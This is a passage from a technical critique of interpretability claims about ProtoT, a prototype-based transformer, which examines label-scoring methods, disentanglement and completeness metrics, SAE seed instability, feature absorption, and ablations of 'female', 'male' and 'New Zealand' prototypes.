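ProtoT gives ten passages for each prototype, but passages can share more than one property. GPT-5.1 labelled a prototype in layer 1 as describing significant risks, problems or stressors, and scored the theme as present in nine of the ten passages. Some are about earthquakes or crops under stress, but one is about a study of deaf children's literacy. In nine of the ten passages, the tokens with the highest write weights also include a verb from the opening statement, such as "are", "has" or "tends". The prototype may therefore respond to the grammar of general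 statements, and the risks may reflect what educational web pages tend to be about.

### Scoring a label on new texts

A better test of a label is whether it predicts a unit's activity on texts not used to write it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two such tests. In detection, a language model is given the label and some new passages and predicts which ones activate the unit. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model classifies whether they fit the label. For a label about the "tight end" position in American football, a mark on "tight end" is correct and a mark on "about" is not. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, a model predicts the unit's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

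Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active cases accepted + share of inactive cases rejected)

Random guessing scores 0.5. A unit might respond equally often to women and to dates, but more strongly to women, and be labeled "women". If the test draws its active passages only from the top of the ranking, this label scores 1. If it draws them from every level of activity, the label misses half of them and scores ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages. The label "women or dates" would score 1 on this second test, so a high score is evidence of a single meaning only if the label names a single concept.

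*Semantic Regexes* (2025) chooses passages by dividing those that activate a unit into ten groups by activation strength and sampling from each. Passages for rarely active units also need careful selection. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text would probably mention neither, so it would not show that the feature has two meanings.

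Researchers can also test whether a label predicts a unit's effect on the model's output. They usually strengthen the unit and check whether the labeled concept appears more often in the model's text. Barez and colleagues expect any unit that stands for a concept to pass such a test.

Testing what activates a feature and testing how it affects the output can give different results. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a feature labelled as being about money and finance that was also strongly active on the marker that opens every text, which has nothing to do with money. Strengthening the feature still steered the output towards financial subjects, so the label described the feature's effect better than it described what activated it.

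### How reliable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much label scores depend on choices that have little to do with the features themselves. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

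reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means a feature gets about the same score each time, and a value near 0 means its score gives little information about how it compares with other features. The researchers treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives the results for SAE features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

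| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Labelling model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection is fairly stable when only the labelling model or the wording changes, but both methods are unreliable when the examples change. A feature that responds to computer code, for instance, may reasonably score differently on another collection, but van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two collections of general web text.

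Averages are much more stable. In Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. The average for all 384 ProtoT prototypes could therefore be reliable even if the score of any one prototype, such as "New Zealand", is mostly noise.

A rule can also score well on fuzzing without using the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored tests of 500 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features and their labels. Most active examples were cut so that the strongest token fell in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and accepted an example whenever its middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code, but a rule that used only the number of marks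 did almost as well (0.969).

The language models did not necessarily use this shortcut. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely made the same mistake. Chen recommends comparing every score with that of the best rule that ignores the label, and checking that the score falls sharply when the labels are shuffled. On ordinary text without the position cue, an open model with 8 billion parameters passed the second check, with a simulation score of 0.194 for the real labels and 0.019 for shuffled ones.

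### How ProtoT's judge works

Yordanov and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label each prototype and score it from the same ten passages, without using detection or fuzzing. The score therefore measures how coherent the top-ranked passages look. It can't reveal a second theme that appears only at moderate activity.

GPT-5.1 gives three scores from 1 to 10. Coverage is the number of passages that contain the main theme, and a second score counts the unrelated themes. Yordanov and colleagues instruct GPT-5.1 to base the third score, disentanglement, on these two. The three scores are therefore not independent evidence, and a mistake about the main theme affects all of them.

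Yordanov and colleagues tell the judge to count any recurring characteristic as a theme, including punctuation. One of their examples has passages about conflict resolution for children, a rabbi's life and help with architecture homework, plus a line of advertising code. They tell the judge to treat this prototype as highly disentangled, with high coverage, because its strongest tokens are all punctuation marks. Like PRISM's prototypes for word endings, such a prototype may have one role, but it isn't a hub for a concept like "women".

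Another example encourages the judge to merge themes. Its strongest tokens include "did know", "does?" and "known as", and the instructions treat "knowledge and questions" as a single theme. The judge also gets two chances to find a theme, because it looks at the strongest tokens first and then reads the full passages if the tokens show no clear pattern.

On average, the judge still counted 3.9 themes per prototype, so by its count the typical prototype has more than one. This average may be too high, because the judge sometimes counts related themes separately. For example, it counted two themes in a prototype for dates and historical periods, with historical description as the second, although it called the two tightly bound. But other instructions encourage the judge to merge themes, so the true average could be higher or lower than 3.9.

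Researchers often use a language model as the judge, but they can check its judgements. *ScopeSAE* (2026) also has one model label and score features from their strongest examples, but compares the model's answers with human annotators' answers. Yordanov and colleagues mention a human evaluation of the prototypes but give no figures for it.

### Does the comparison favour the SAE?

The average disentanglement score was 6.52 for prototypes, 5.91 for the better of two sets of SAE features from the LLaMA-style model, and 3.20 for random sentences. Prototype and SAE feature scores each have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the prototypes' lead of 0.61 is about 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prototype would outscore a randomly chosen SAE feature about 59% of the time. The gap is small, but with 384 units on each side, it is unlikely to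 be due to chance in which units were scored.

The result also depends on the measure. Average coverage was almost identical, at 7.88 for prototypes and 7.86 for SAE features. When van der Ben and colleagues compared SAE designs, one pair differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing. A lead of 0.3 on a single judge's score could similarly disappear with another method.

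The comparison included every prototype but only 32 of the 4,096 features in each layer's SAE. Yordanov and colleagues chose either the features with the highest variance in activation or those that were active most often. They argue that this selection favours the SAE because it picks out the most informative features.

But informative features may not have clear meanings. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Choosing features by how often they are active also tends to exclude narrow concepts, since a feature for "New Zealand", for example, should rarely be active.

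Choosing features by variance has a similar bias. If a feature is active on a share *p* of tokens, always at strength *a*, its variance is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). At equal strength, a feature active on 20% of tokens has about 16 times the variance of one active on 1%. Rare features can still be chosen if they are very strong, which may be why this set did better than the one chosen by frequency (5.91 against 5.52).

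So the selection may have put the SAE at a disadvantage. But randomly chosen features might score even lower, since most of the random SAE features that Ye and colleagues examined had no recognisable meaning. Scoring a random sample of active features would show whether the selection hurt the SAE's score, and *ScopeSAE* already samples its features this way.

### What random sentences cannot rule out

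The prototypes' lead over random sentences is much larger, at about two standard deviations, which shows that the judge doesn't give high scores to everything. But SAE features lead random sentences by 2.71 points, compared with 3.32 for the prototypes, so little of the lead is specific to ProtoT.

Random sentences are also a weak baseline. The BERT results suggest that ranking texts by almost any direction in a trained model may produce ten similar passages, and the judge would score them highly for their similarity whether or not the model used that direction.

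A stronger control would score random vectors in place of the trained prototypes. Yordanov and colleagues overwrite prototypes with random numbers in their ablations, so they would only need to rank the texts again and send the new top ten to GPT-5.1. If random vectors in the trained model averaged 6, most of the prototypes' lead over random sentences would come from the way the model groups similar text. Repeating the scoring on an untrained ProtoT would show how much of the result comes from the design alone.

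Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They warn against trusting the interpretations too much, describe the labels as approximations, and add that features found in ordinary transformers carry similar risks. That last point is a fair defence of the comparison, since the same judge assessed both kinds of unit, but it does not support the claim that prototypes are separate concepts. If the judge misses second meanings in both, ProtoT could score better than the ordinary transformer even if most of its prototypes are mixed.

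### What would count against the claim

A fair test would label each prototype with a single concept, based on half of the texts, and use that label to predict the write weights on the other half. The test passages should cover every level of activity and include texts from outside FineWeb-Edu. Repeating the test with shuffled labels, and with labels written for random vectors, would provide a comparison.

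Some low scores would not count against the claim. A "COVID" prototype should have few good matches in nineteenth-century novels, and would fail there only if it responded strongly to something else. The results would count against the claim if labels for trained prototypes predicted no better than labels for random vectors, or if most labels worked only for the strongest passages while unrelated themes accounted for much of the remaining write weight.

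## Whether each concept keeps to one unit

Even perfect labels for all 384 prototypes would not show how many prototypes respond to each concept. If ten prototypes responded only to women, all ten would get the label "women" and a high score from the judge, but none would be the single hub for women. Checking for this requires starting with a concept and measuring how strongly every unit responds to it. Yordanov and colleagues did not do this systematically. They looked through top-activating passages for prototypes with a clear theme, such as the "female" prototype in layer 9, but did not measure how strongly the other 31 prototypes in that layer respond to the same theme.

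### Scoring units and concepts

In 2018, Eastwood and Williams proposed a method that covers both directions. It needs texts labeled with the concepts they contain. For each concept, researchers train a classifier to detect it from the activations of all the units, then record how much the classifier relies on each unit. *DCI-ES* (2022), which extends the method, calls the result a matrix of relative importances, R, where Rᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to predicting concept j.

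A unit has high disentanglement if most of its importance goes to one concept:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₘ Rᵢₘ

A concept has high completeness if most of its importance comes from one unit:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log_L qᵢⱼ, where qᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₘ Rₘⱼ

K is the number of concepts and L is the number of units. Both sums are negative entropies, which measure how widely the importance is spread. Each score is 1 if all the importance is in one place and 0 if it is spread evenly. In the terms used earlier, disentanglement measures whether each unit holds one theme, and completeness measures whether each theme keeps to one unit. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) notes that researchers also use "disentanglement" for the whole set of properties, which makes it easy to mistake a good score on one for a good score on both.

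Suppose that a model has three units and that three concepts matter. Units A and B respond only to "women", and unit C responds equally to "COVID" and "New Zealand".

| | Women | COVID | New Zealand | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Completeness | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | |

Unit C is equally important for two concepts, so its disentanglement is 1 + 2 × 0.5 × log₃ 0.5 = 1 − log₃ 2, or about 0.37. The importance for "women" is split equally between two units, so its completeness is also about 0.37. All the other values are 1. Someone labelling the units by their top passages would notice the problem with unit C if both themes appeared there, but would miss the problem with "women" because units A and B each appear to represent a single concept.

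Overall completeness is the unweighted average over concepts, 0.79. Overall disentanglement is an average over units, weighted by each unit's total importance, so a unit that doesn't help predict anything hardly affects the result, as *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) explains. Unit C carries two of the three concepts and gets two thirds of the weight, which lowers overall disentanglement to 0.58.

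Completeness scores (C) are hard to compare between models because the base of the logarithm is the number of units (L). A concept that splits evenly over two units scores 0.37 in a model with three units but 0.88 in one with 384. A score near 0.9 could therefore look like success for ProtoT even if the concept has two hubs. Converting the score back into an effective number of units, L^(1−C), makes comparison easier and gives 2 in both cases.

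*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) also criticizes the entropy formula. It argues that a unit should score high if it reflects one concept well and all the others equally poorly, but the formula gives such a unit a lower score. In the paper's counterexample, a representation that meets this standard scores only 0.6. With three concepts, a unit with importances of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.42, while a unit with 0.8, 0.2 and 0 scores 0.54, even though it reflects a second concept more strongly. Prototypes all respond a little to everything, so it would be sensible to report the largest share of importance alongside the entropy score.

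Completeness can also be too high when two prototypes carry the same information, because a classifier that favours few inputs may use only one of them. The concept then gets a completeness of 1 although two units hold it. The scores are also unreliable if the classifier is inaccurate, so Eastwood and Williams included a third score, informativeness, which measures how well the units together predict the concept. *DCI-ES* adds that this score depends on the classifier, which must be powerful enough to extract the information in the units. Low informativeness with a suitable classifier would mean that the prototypes have no hub for the concept, perhaps because the feed-forward layers handle it.

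### What the text alone cannot determine

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) contains a theorem that gives reason to doubt that enough training text would lead every good model to the same units. The theorem applies to models that learn from data without labels for the underlying factors, and it assumes that the factors vary independently.

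Suppose that texts differ only in how formal and how cheerful they are, and that these two qualities are independent and follow the same bell curve. One model has a unit for each quality. Another turns these axes by 45 degrees, so it has a unit for formality plus cheerfulness and a unit for formality minus cheerfulness, both divided by √2. These mixed units are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Both models can therefore account for exactly the same texts, and no amount of text can show which pair of units is right.

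For other distributions, the proof rescales each factor until it follows a bell curve, then rotates the axes and undoes the rescaling. This gives infinitely many alternative sets of factors. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), a thesis that covers the same result, explains that changing any one of the original factors changes every factor in the alternative set. A model that separates one set therefore has to entangle the other.

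The theorem rules out a guarantee of separation from the data alone, so if prototypes match human concepts, some assumption in the model, the training or the data must be responsible. It does not show that separation fails in practice. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem covers only independent factors, although its authors expect a similar result for dependent ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that makes some solutions more natural than others, so a model may still find the right factors.

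Sparsity is one such assumption, and it suits concepts well. Most texts mention neither women nor volcanoes, and few mention both. With one unit for each, a text about either subject activates one unit. With the axes turned by 45 degrees, it activates both, and for one of the two subjects it makes a unit negative. A limit on the number of active units and a ban on negative activations therefore both favour the original axes. (The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it requires smoothly varying factors, and a concept that is completely absent from most texts isn't one.)

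PRISM has both restrictions. It also assumes that final states form clusters and that a prototype should sit near the centre of one. Some image models force each prototype to equal the state of a real example, but Ley and colleagues do not, because a state in a language model stands for a range of possible next words. None of these assumptions stops two prototypes from settling in the same cluster, and the clustering terms don't push prototypes apart. The reconstruction term discourages duplicates, since a duplicate could have covered something else, but this pressure is weaker than pushing prototypes apart directly.

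ProtoT makes different assumptions. A token's write weights are always positive and add up to one, each prototype responds to a single direction, and a later token must read each channel as a whole. The argument that unrelated meanings blur in a shared channel counts against mixing several concepts in one unit, but not against spreading one concept across several units.

The limited number of prototypes is the only thing in ProtoT that discourages duplicates, and its effect seems to be small. Halving the number per layer from 32 to 16 raised the 6-layer model's perplexity only slightly, so a model with 32 could use half of them for duplicates with little effect on perplexity. Dividing a concept between prototypes could even help, because each prototype has its own half-life. Two "women" prototypes could gather the same words, one over the last sentence and the other over the last paragraph.

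### Features that change with the seed

If every concept had one natural unit, separate training runs should find the same units. SAEs allow a clean test because researchers can train several on the same model and text, changing only the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with SAEs of about 131,000 features on a feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same kind of disagreement in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several types of SAE. They conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up a model's internal states but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

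SAE features were more stable when training penalised total activity than when a TopK rule kept a fixed number of the strongest features, even at the same level of sparsity. PRISM also uses a TopK rule, and its prototypes start as random vectors, so it would be useful to compare PRISM models trained from different seeds. Ley and colleagues themselves note, in discussing methods for tracing predictions to training data, that each run yields one of many possible models.

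*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), an earlier paper, seems to disagree. It reports that its SAE training was robust to the seed, based on two seeds and a sample of SAEs from three layers. But two runs can be equally accurate and equally sparse with different features, so robust training results don't rule out features that change with the seed.

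Counting all features equally, as the 30% figure does, exaggerates how much of the important content changes between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each SAE feature the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the model's states and keep its predictions accurate. Unstable features each had little effect, and most responded to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of letters.

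Gerasimov and colleagues also found a pattern in the unstable features. In an artificial dataset where they knew the true features, some of these features took up several dimensions at once. Different SAEs recovered the same small subspace but divided it up differently. For example, an object's orientation could take up two dimensions, one for its sine and one for its cosine. One SAE might place its features at 0 and 90 degrees in that plane, and another at 45 and 135. No feature in the first would have a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any in the second, yet both pairs would cover the same plane. The pairs differ by a rotation, as in the theorem, but here the rotation is confined to a small part of the model's internal space.

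This result favours a compromise between the views on concept hubs, in which some concepts have a unit that reappears across runs, while for others only the group reappears. If ProtoT's prototypes behave like SAE features, those for common themes such as "women" should be stable, and those for rare words should not. This is a guess, because SAEs have thousands of features and a ProtoT layer has 32 prototypes.

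Changing ProtoT's seed produces a different language model, whereas changing an SAE's seed leaves the language model unchanged. An SAE feature that disappears under a new seed may therefore have been a product of the tool. A ProtoT prototype that doesn't return was still a working part of the first model, but its theme arose by chance in that run. Researchers can't match prototypes between two ProtoT models by comparing their vectors, because each model develops its own internal space. They would have to run both models on the same texts and look for pairs of prototypes whose write weights rise and fall together.

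Yordanov and colleagues found a "COVID" prototype in each of three runs, but with 384 prototypes to choose from, the best match for a chosen theme will often look convincing. Matching all the prototypes across both models would be a harder test. If a third of them had a close match, ProtoT would do about as well as the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, although the percentages would not be strictly comparable.

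### When concepts split or absorb one another

The number of available units also affects which concepts get their own. A small SAE dictionary might have a single feature that responds to women, while a larger one might have separate features for women in sport, women's health and women in history. Researchers call this feature splitting. It lowers the completeness of "women", whose effective number of units rises from one to three, but gives each narrower concept its own unit. Whether splitting counts as a failure depends on the list of concepts, so researchers have to fix the list before they look at the units. The examples from ProtoT already differ greatly in breadth, since "women" covers half of humanity and "New Zealand" a single country.

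Absorption does more damage because it leaves a hole in a unit whose label still looks right. It can occur when one concept is a special case of another, as "New Zealand" is of "country". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the penalty on total activity in an SAE encourages it. Take a direction f₁ for "country" and a direction f₂ for what is particular to New Zealand. A text about France gives the state f₁, and a text about New Zealand gives f₁ + f₂. The proof considers a range of solutions that depend on a number δ between 0 and 1. In a simple version, the two features behave as follows on the text about New Zealand:

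"country" feature: activation 1 − δ, direction f₁

"New Zealand" feature: activation 1, direction f₂ + δf₁

The two contributions sum to f₁ + f₂ for every δ, so the reconstruction is always perfect. The total activity is 2 − δ, which is lowest at δ = 1 (full absorption). There, the "country" feature is inactive on New Zealand, and the "New Zealand" feature contributes all of f₁ + f₂. Many SAEs fix the length of each direction at 1. In that case, if f₁ and f₂ are at right angles, full absorption still reduces the total activity from 2 to 1.41. Absorption reduces the total activity as long as New Zealand occurs in the text at all.

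The concept "country" now depends on two features, so editing the first, the "country" feature, would not affect New Zealand. Someone who read that feature's top examples would see France, Brazil and Japan and find nothing wrong.

ProtoT has no penalty on activity, but its softmax could produce a similar hole. Suppose that, after division by the temperature, the token "France" has a match of 3 with a "countries" prototype and 0 with the other 31 prototypes. The "countries" prototype then gets 39% of the token's write weight. Suppose that "Zealand" also has a match of 3 with "countries", but a match of 5 with a "New Zealand" prototype. Then "New Zealand" gets 75% and "countries" gets 10%. A ranking by write weight for "countries" would place texts about New Zealand far below those about France, even though the prototype matches both tokens equally well. PRISM's limit on active prototypes can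 have this effect too, because using one prototype instead of two leaves room for another to be active.

### Label scores with 16, 32 and 64 prototypes

Yordanov and colleagues also ran their machine labelling on models with 16 and 64 prototypes per layer and on two more runs with 32. They show the scores as histograms and don't state the averages in the text, so the comparison doesn't support a precise claim about whether scores rise or fall with the number of prototypes.

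The comparison could still help explain why some prototypes mix several themes. If the cause is having too few prototypes for each theme to get its own, disentanglement should be lowest with 16 prototypes per layer and highest with 64. Similar scores at all three sizes would suggest another cause, such as weak pressure to separate concepts that rarely appear together.

The histograms could not show whether each concept keeps to one unit, however clear they were. If doubling the number of prototypes gave every concept a second, identical prototype, each copy would have the same top passages and scores as the original, so the histogram would be twice as tall and otherwise unchanged. The extra seeds have a similar limit, because two runs could have the same distribution of scores with quite different themes, just as SAE training can give stable results with changing features. Similar histograms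 across seeds would still be good evidence that the average score isn't an accident of one run.

Researchers could learn more from the same models by fixing a list of concepts and calculating the effective number of prototypes for each one at all three sizes. If "women" took up one prototype whether a layer had 16, 32 or 64, it would be a natural unit for the model. If it took up one, then two, then four as the layer grew, the number would mostly reflect how many prototypes the designers had provided.

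### A test on ProtoT

This test needs texts labelled for a few hundred concepts. Language models can do the labelling, as they did for Steerling's much larger library. Researchers would then train a separate classifier for each pair of prototype and concept, and compare the best prototype in a layer with the second best, with the rest and with all 32 together. Testing prototypes one at a time avoids the problem with copies, because no classifier can give weight to one copy at the expense of the other.

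The classifiers should use each prototype's match with the token before the softmax, because the write weights add up to one and would be misleading. If the "women" prototype takes 60% of a token's weight, the other 31 share the remaining 40%, and a classifier could detect "women" from an unusually low weight on a punctuation prototype. The concept would then seem to be spread across all the prototypes even if only one represented it.

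Completeness also needs to be measured within each layer. The residual stream carries information forward, so a concept could have one prototype in each of the 12 layers. Its completeness would then be only 0.58 across the whole model but 1 within every layer. This would make the concept harder to edit, but it would not contradict the idea of a hub. Two prototypes in the same layer with very different half-lives would be a borderline case, since one could handle the concept over short distances and the other over long ones.

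If many prototypes in a layer detected "women" about as well as the best one did, that would count against the claim. Testing random vectors in place of the prototypes would help to explain such a result. If the random vectors did equally well, the concept would be readable from almost any direction, and the prototype named after it would have no special role. If they did much worse, the prototypes would represent the concept jointly. Yordanov and colleagues say only that prototypes can "largely" be treated as separate hubs, so a few such concepts would weaken the claim only slightly. The claim would fail if most of the listed concepts showed this pattern, including common ones such as "women", which are the most likely to have their own prototype.

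## Whether removing a unit changes only its own concept

A classifier may detect "women" from a single prototype even if the model never uses that prototype to predict words about women. Yordanov and colleagues therefore removed prototypes and measured how the predictions changed. They say in their summary for a general audience that adjusting prototypes can change the model's behavior "in targeted ways". If so, removing the "female" prototype should make words about women less likely and leave other predictions alone.

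### How the removals worked

Re-initialisation replaces a prototype's vector with random numbers of the same size as those it had before training. Both gates use this vector, so the change affects what enters the channel and what later tokens read from it. Write-gate masking sets the prototype's write weight to zero at every token, and read-gate masking does the same to its read weight.

Yordanov and colleagues chose three prototypes from layer 9. Prototype 7 responds to words such as "women" and "girls". Prototype 18 responds to "man" and "boy", although the researchers say it only partly encodes a "male" concept. Prototype 2, the control, has no clear preference for either gender.

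Yordanov and colleagues tested these prototypes on seven sentences. The seed sentence, about a government strategy for women and girls in sport, was the passage that most strongly activated the "female" prototype's write gate. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the other six on similar themes, each containing both "women" and "girls". The researchers excluded cases where the intact model gave the target word a probability below 1%, leaving five sentences for "women".

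### One sentence carries the result

The table gives the relative change in the probability of "women" after each removal.

| Sentence | Baseline | "Female", re-initialised | "Female", write mask | "Female", read mask | "Male", write mask | Control, write mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities (seed) | 3.21% | −17.8% | −16.6% | +7.6% | +17.0% | +2.3% |
| Empowering | 4.24% | −3.0% | +1.4% | −3.1% | +7.1% | +0.4% |
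| Protecting rights | 13.54% | +1.4% | −2.3% | +1.6% | −1.0% | −0.2% |
| Equal opportunities | 10.14% | −0.7% | +3.5% | −0.8% | +2.2% | +0.5% |
| Climate change | 11.87% | +1.8% | −1.7% | +1.9% | −2.6% | −0.3% |
| Mean | 8.60% | −3.7% | −3.1% | +1.4% | +4.5% | +0.5% |

In the seed sentence, masking the "female" prototype's write gate lowers the probability of "women" from 3.21% to about 2.68%. Across the five sentences, the probability falls by 0.13 percentage points on average. The mean relative change is −3.1%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no average effect. Without the seed sentence, the mean relative change is +0.2%.

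Yordanov and colleagues picked the seed sentence because it activates this prototype strongly. The result for that sentence shows that the prototype can matter for "women", but it is weak evidence of how often it does.

In the four generated sentences, masking the "female" write gate changed the probability of "women" by an average of 2.2%, ignoring direction, compared with 0.3% for the control. The "female" prototype therefore affects these predictions more than the control does, but it doesn't reliably make "women" more likely. The control may have had less effect because it received little weight in these sentences, so a fair control would need to match the "female" prototype in its total write and read weights.

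"Girls" follows a similar pattern. In the seed sentence, write masking lowers its probability by 10.7%, from 2.80% to 2.50%. In the sentences about empowering, rights and equal opportunities, where the model already gives "girls" a probability of 60% to 79%, its probability changes by less than half a percent. Yordanov and colleagues suggest that very predictable words depend less on any single prototype.

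A word that already has a high probability also has less room for a large relative change, but this explains only part of the difference. Comparing log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a word's probability to the probability of everything else, corrects for this. In the seed sentence, masking the "female" write gate lowers the log-odds of "women" by 0.19. In the sentence about empowering, where "girls" has a baseline probability of 68.6%, the same shift would lower that probability by about 6%, but it rose by 0.4%.

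### Why the seed sentence might differ

Another possible explanation is more favorable to ProtoT. A channel holds information from words that the model has already read. In the seed sentence, "women and girls" appears before "inequalities of", so the "female" channel holds relevant information. In the other four sentences, "women" is the first word about women. When the model predicts it after "programs that focus on empowering", the channel holds an average of words such as "organizations" and "programs", and removing that average could make "women" either more or less likely.

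On this reading, the prototype works as a hub for women once a text has mentioned them, and most of the sentences do not test this. The results for "girls" fit this reading less well. In the generated sentences, "girls" comes right after "women and", so the model has just read a word that should enter the channel, yet masking still has almost no effect. The model may be able to complete "women and girls" without this channel, however, because it is a stock phrase.

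A better test would use pairs of passages that end the same way, where only one mentions women earlier. If the prototype is a hub, removing it should weaken the prediction of "women" much more in the passage with the earlier mention. A hundred such pairs would be easy to generate without selecting them by how strongly they activate the prototype.

### The two masks should agree

In all five sentences, masking the "female" write gate and masking its read gate move "women" in opposite directions. Yordanov and colleagues take the stronger effects of write masking as a sign that the write gate is often the main bottleneck for storing concepts. But ProtoT's formulas imply that the two masks should have exactly the same effect.

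Prototype k adds the product rᵢₖcᵢₖ to the mixer's sum, where rᵢₖ is its read weight and cᵢₖ is what its channel holds. Masking the read gate sets rᵢₖ to zero, and masking the write gate empties the channel, which sets cᵢₖ to zero. Either way, the product is zero and the other 31 products stay the same, so every later part of the model should receive the same input whichever gate is masked. Yordanov and colleagues also describe zeroing either gate's output as equivalent to removing the whole channel.

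The measured effects of −16.6% and +7.6% therefore can't both come from removing the channel and nothing else. Perhaps the code rescales the remaining weights to add up to one again, which would change the other channels as well. The division in the running average may also be a cause. With every write weight at zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and code often avoids this by adding a tiny constant. If this code adds the constant to the weights themselves, the division would scale them back up, and write masking would replace the channel's contents with a plain average of recent tokens instead of removing them.

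The main result depends on which masking method removes the channel more cleanly. If read masking does, removing the "female" channel made "women" *more* likely in the sentence that activates it most. Re-initialisation doesn't settle which method is cleaner, because it agrees with write masking in the seed sentence and with read masking, to within 0.2 percentage points, in the other four. Deleting the product rᵢₖcᵢₖ from the sum and leaving both gates unchanged would be a direct check.

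### Do "male" and "female" compete?

The main evidence for calling prototypes "interacting" hubs comes from the "male" prototype. Masking its write gate raises the probability of "women" in the seed sentence by 17%, from 3.21% to 3.75%, and re-initialising it raises the probability by 11.5%. Yordanov and colleagues infer that the model balances opposing concepts. They add that masking separates the two prototypes more sharply than re-initialisation does, because the gap between the prototypes' effects is 33.6 points with masking and 29.3 with re-initialisation.

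Both figures come from the seed sentence. In the other four sentences, removing the "male" prototype moves "women" in the same direction as removing the "female" one, with all three methods. For example, write-masking either prototype raises "women" in the sentences about empowering and equal opportunities and lowers it in the other two. If the prototypes supported opposite concepts, removing them should have opposite effects. The claim that disrupting the "male" prototype "consistently" raises female words is also too strong, because re-initialising it lowers "women" in two of the five sentences.

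Channels never exchange information directly, so the outputs of the two prototypes are first combined when the mixer adds them. The sum passes through the layer's feed-forward part and then through layers 10 and 11, where it can change the gates. The final probabilities of all words in the vocabulary must sum to one, so raising the probability of one word lowers the combined probability of the others.

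Re-initialising one prototype can also affect another in a simpler way, through the softmax in the gates. Suppose that, after division by the temperature, the token "girls" has a match of 3 with the "female" prototype, 2 with the "male" one and 0 with the other 30. The "female" prototype then gets 35% of the token's write weight. If the new random vector for the "male" prototype has a match of 0, the "female" share rises to 39%. Any two prototypes that respond to the same tokens would change each other's share in this way, so the effect doesn't require the model to represent men and women as opposites.

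The effect on the channel would be smaller than these percentages suggest, because with mass normalisation the channel's contents change only if tokens that also matched the "male" prototype gain more than other tokens.

Competition in the gates can't explain the effect of masking, because a mask applied after the softmax leaves the other 31 weights unchanged, including the "female" channel's. Unless the code rescales the weights, the 17% rise must come from removing what the "male" channel added to the residual stream.

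The probability of "women" rises from 3.21% to 3.75% if its own score stays the same and the rival words lose 15% of their combined weight before the final softmax. That loss need not involve gender, because the rivals after "the inequalities of" might include "the", "income" or "race" as well as "men". Removing any channel that supports a likely rival will raise the probability of "women".

Measuring the probabilities of "men" and "boys" would help to distinguish these explanations. If the "male" prototype supports words about men, removing it should lower their probabilities, and removing the "female" prototype should not. Yordanov and colleagues focused on "women" and "girls", so their experiment shows only half of the pattern that separate hubs should produce.

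To test for an interaction, researchers would also need to remove both prototypes at once. In the seed sentence, write masking the "female" prototype lowers the log-odds of "women" by 0.19, and write masking the "male" one raises them by 0.16. If the two effects add up, removing both should leave the probability of "women" at about 3.13%. A clearly different result would show that the effect of one prototype depends on the presence of the other. Mueller and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on SAE features and found almost perfectly additive effects, so one shouldn't assume an interaction between prototypes without testing for it.

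### New Zealand and mental health

The "New Zealand" prototype, number 9 in layer 5, gives the best support for the claim that removing a unit changes only its own concept. Yordanov and colleagues measured the probability of "Zealand" in four sentences about the country's history. Write masking lowered the probability by 21.5% after "the Dutch explorer Abel Tasman named New" and by 12.5% in a sentence about the Treaty of Waitangi. Re-initialisation lowered it in all four sentences, by 20.7%, 12.4%, 1.1% and 3.5%.

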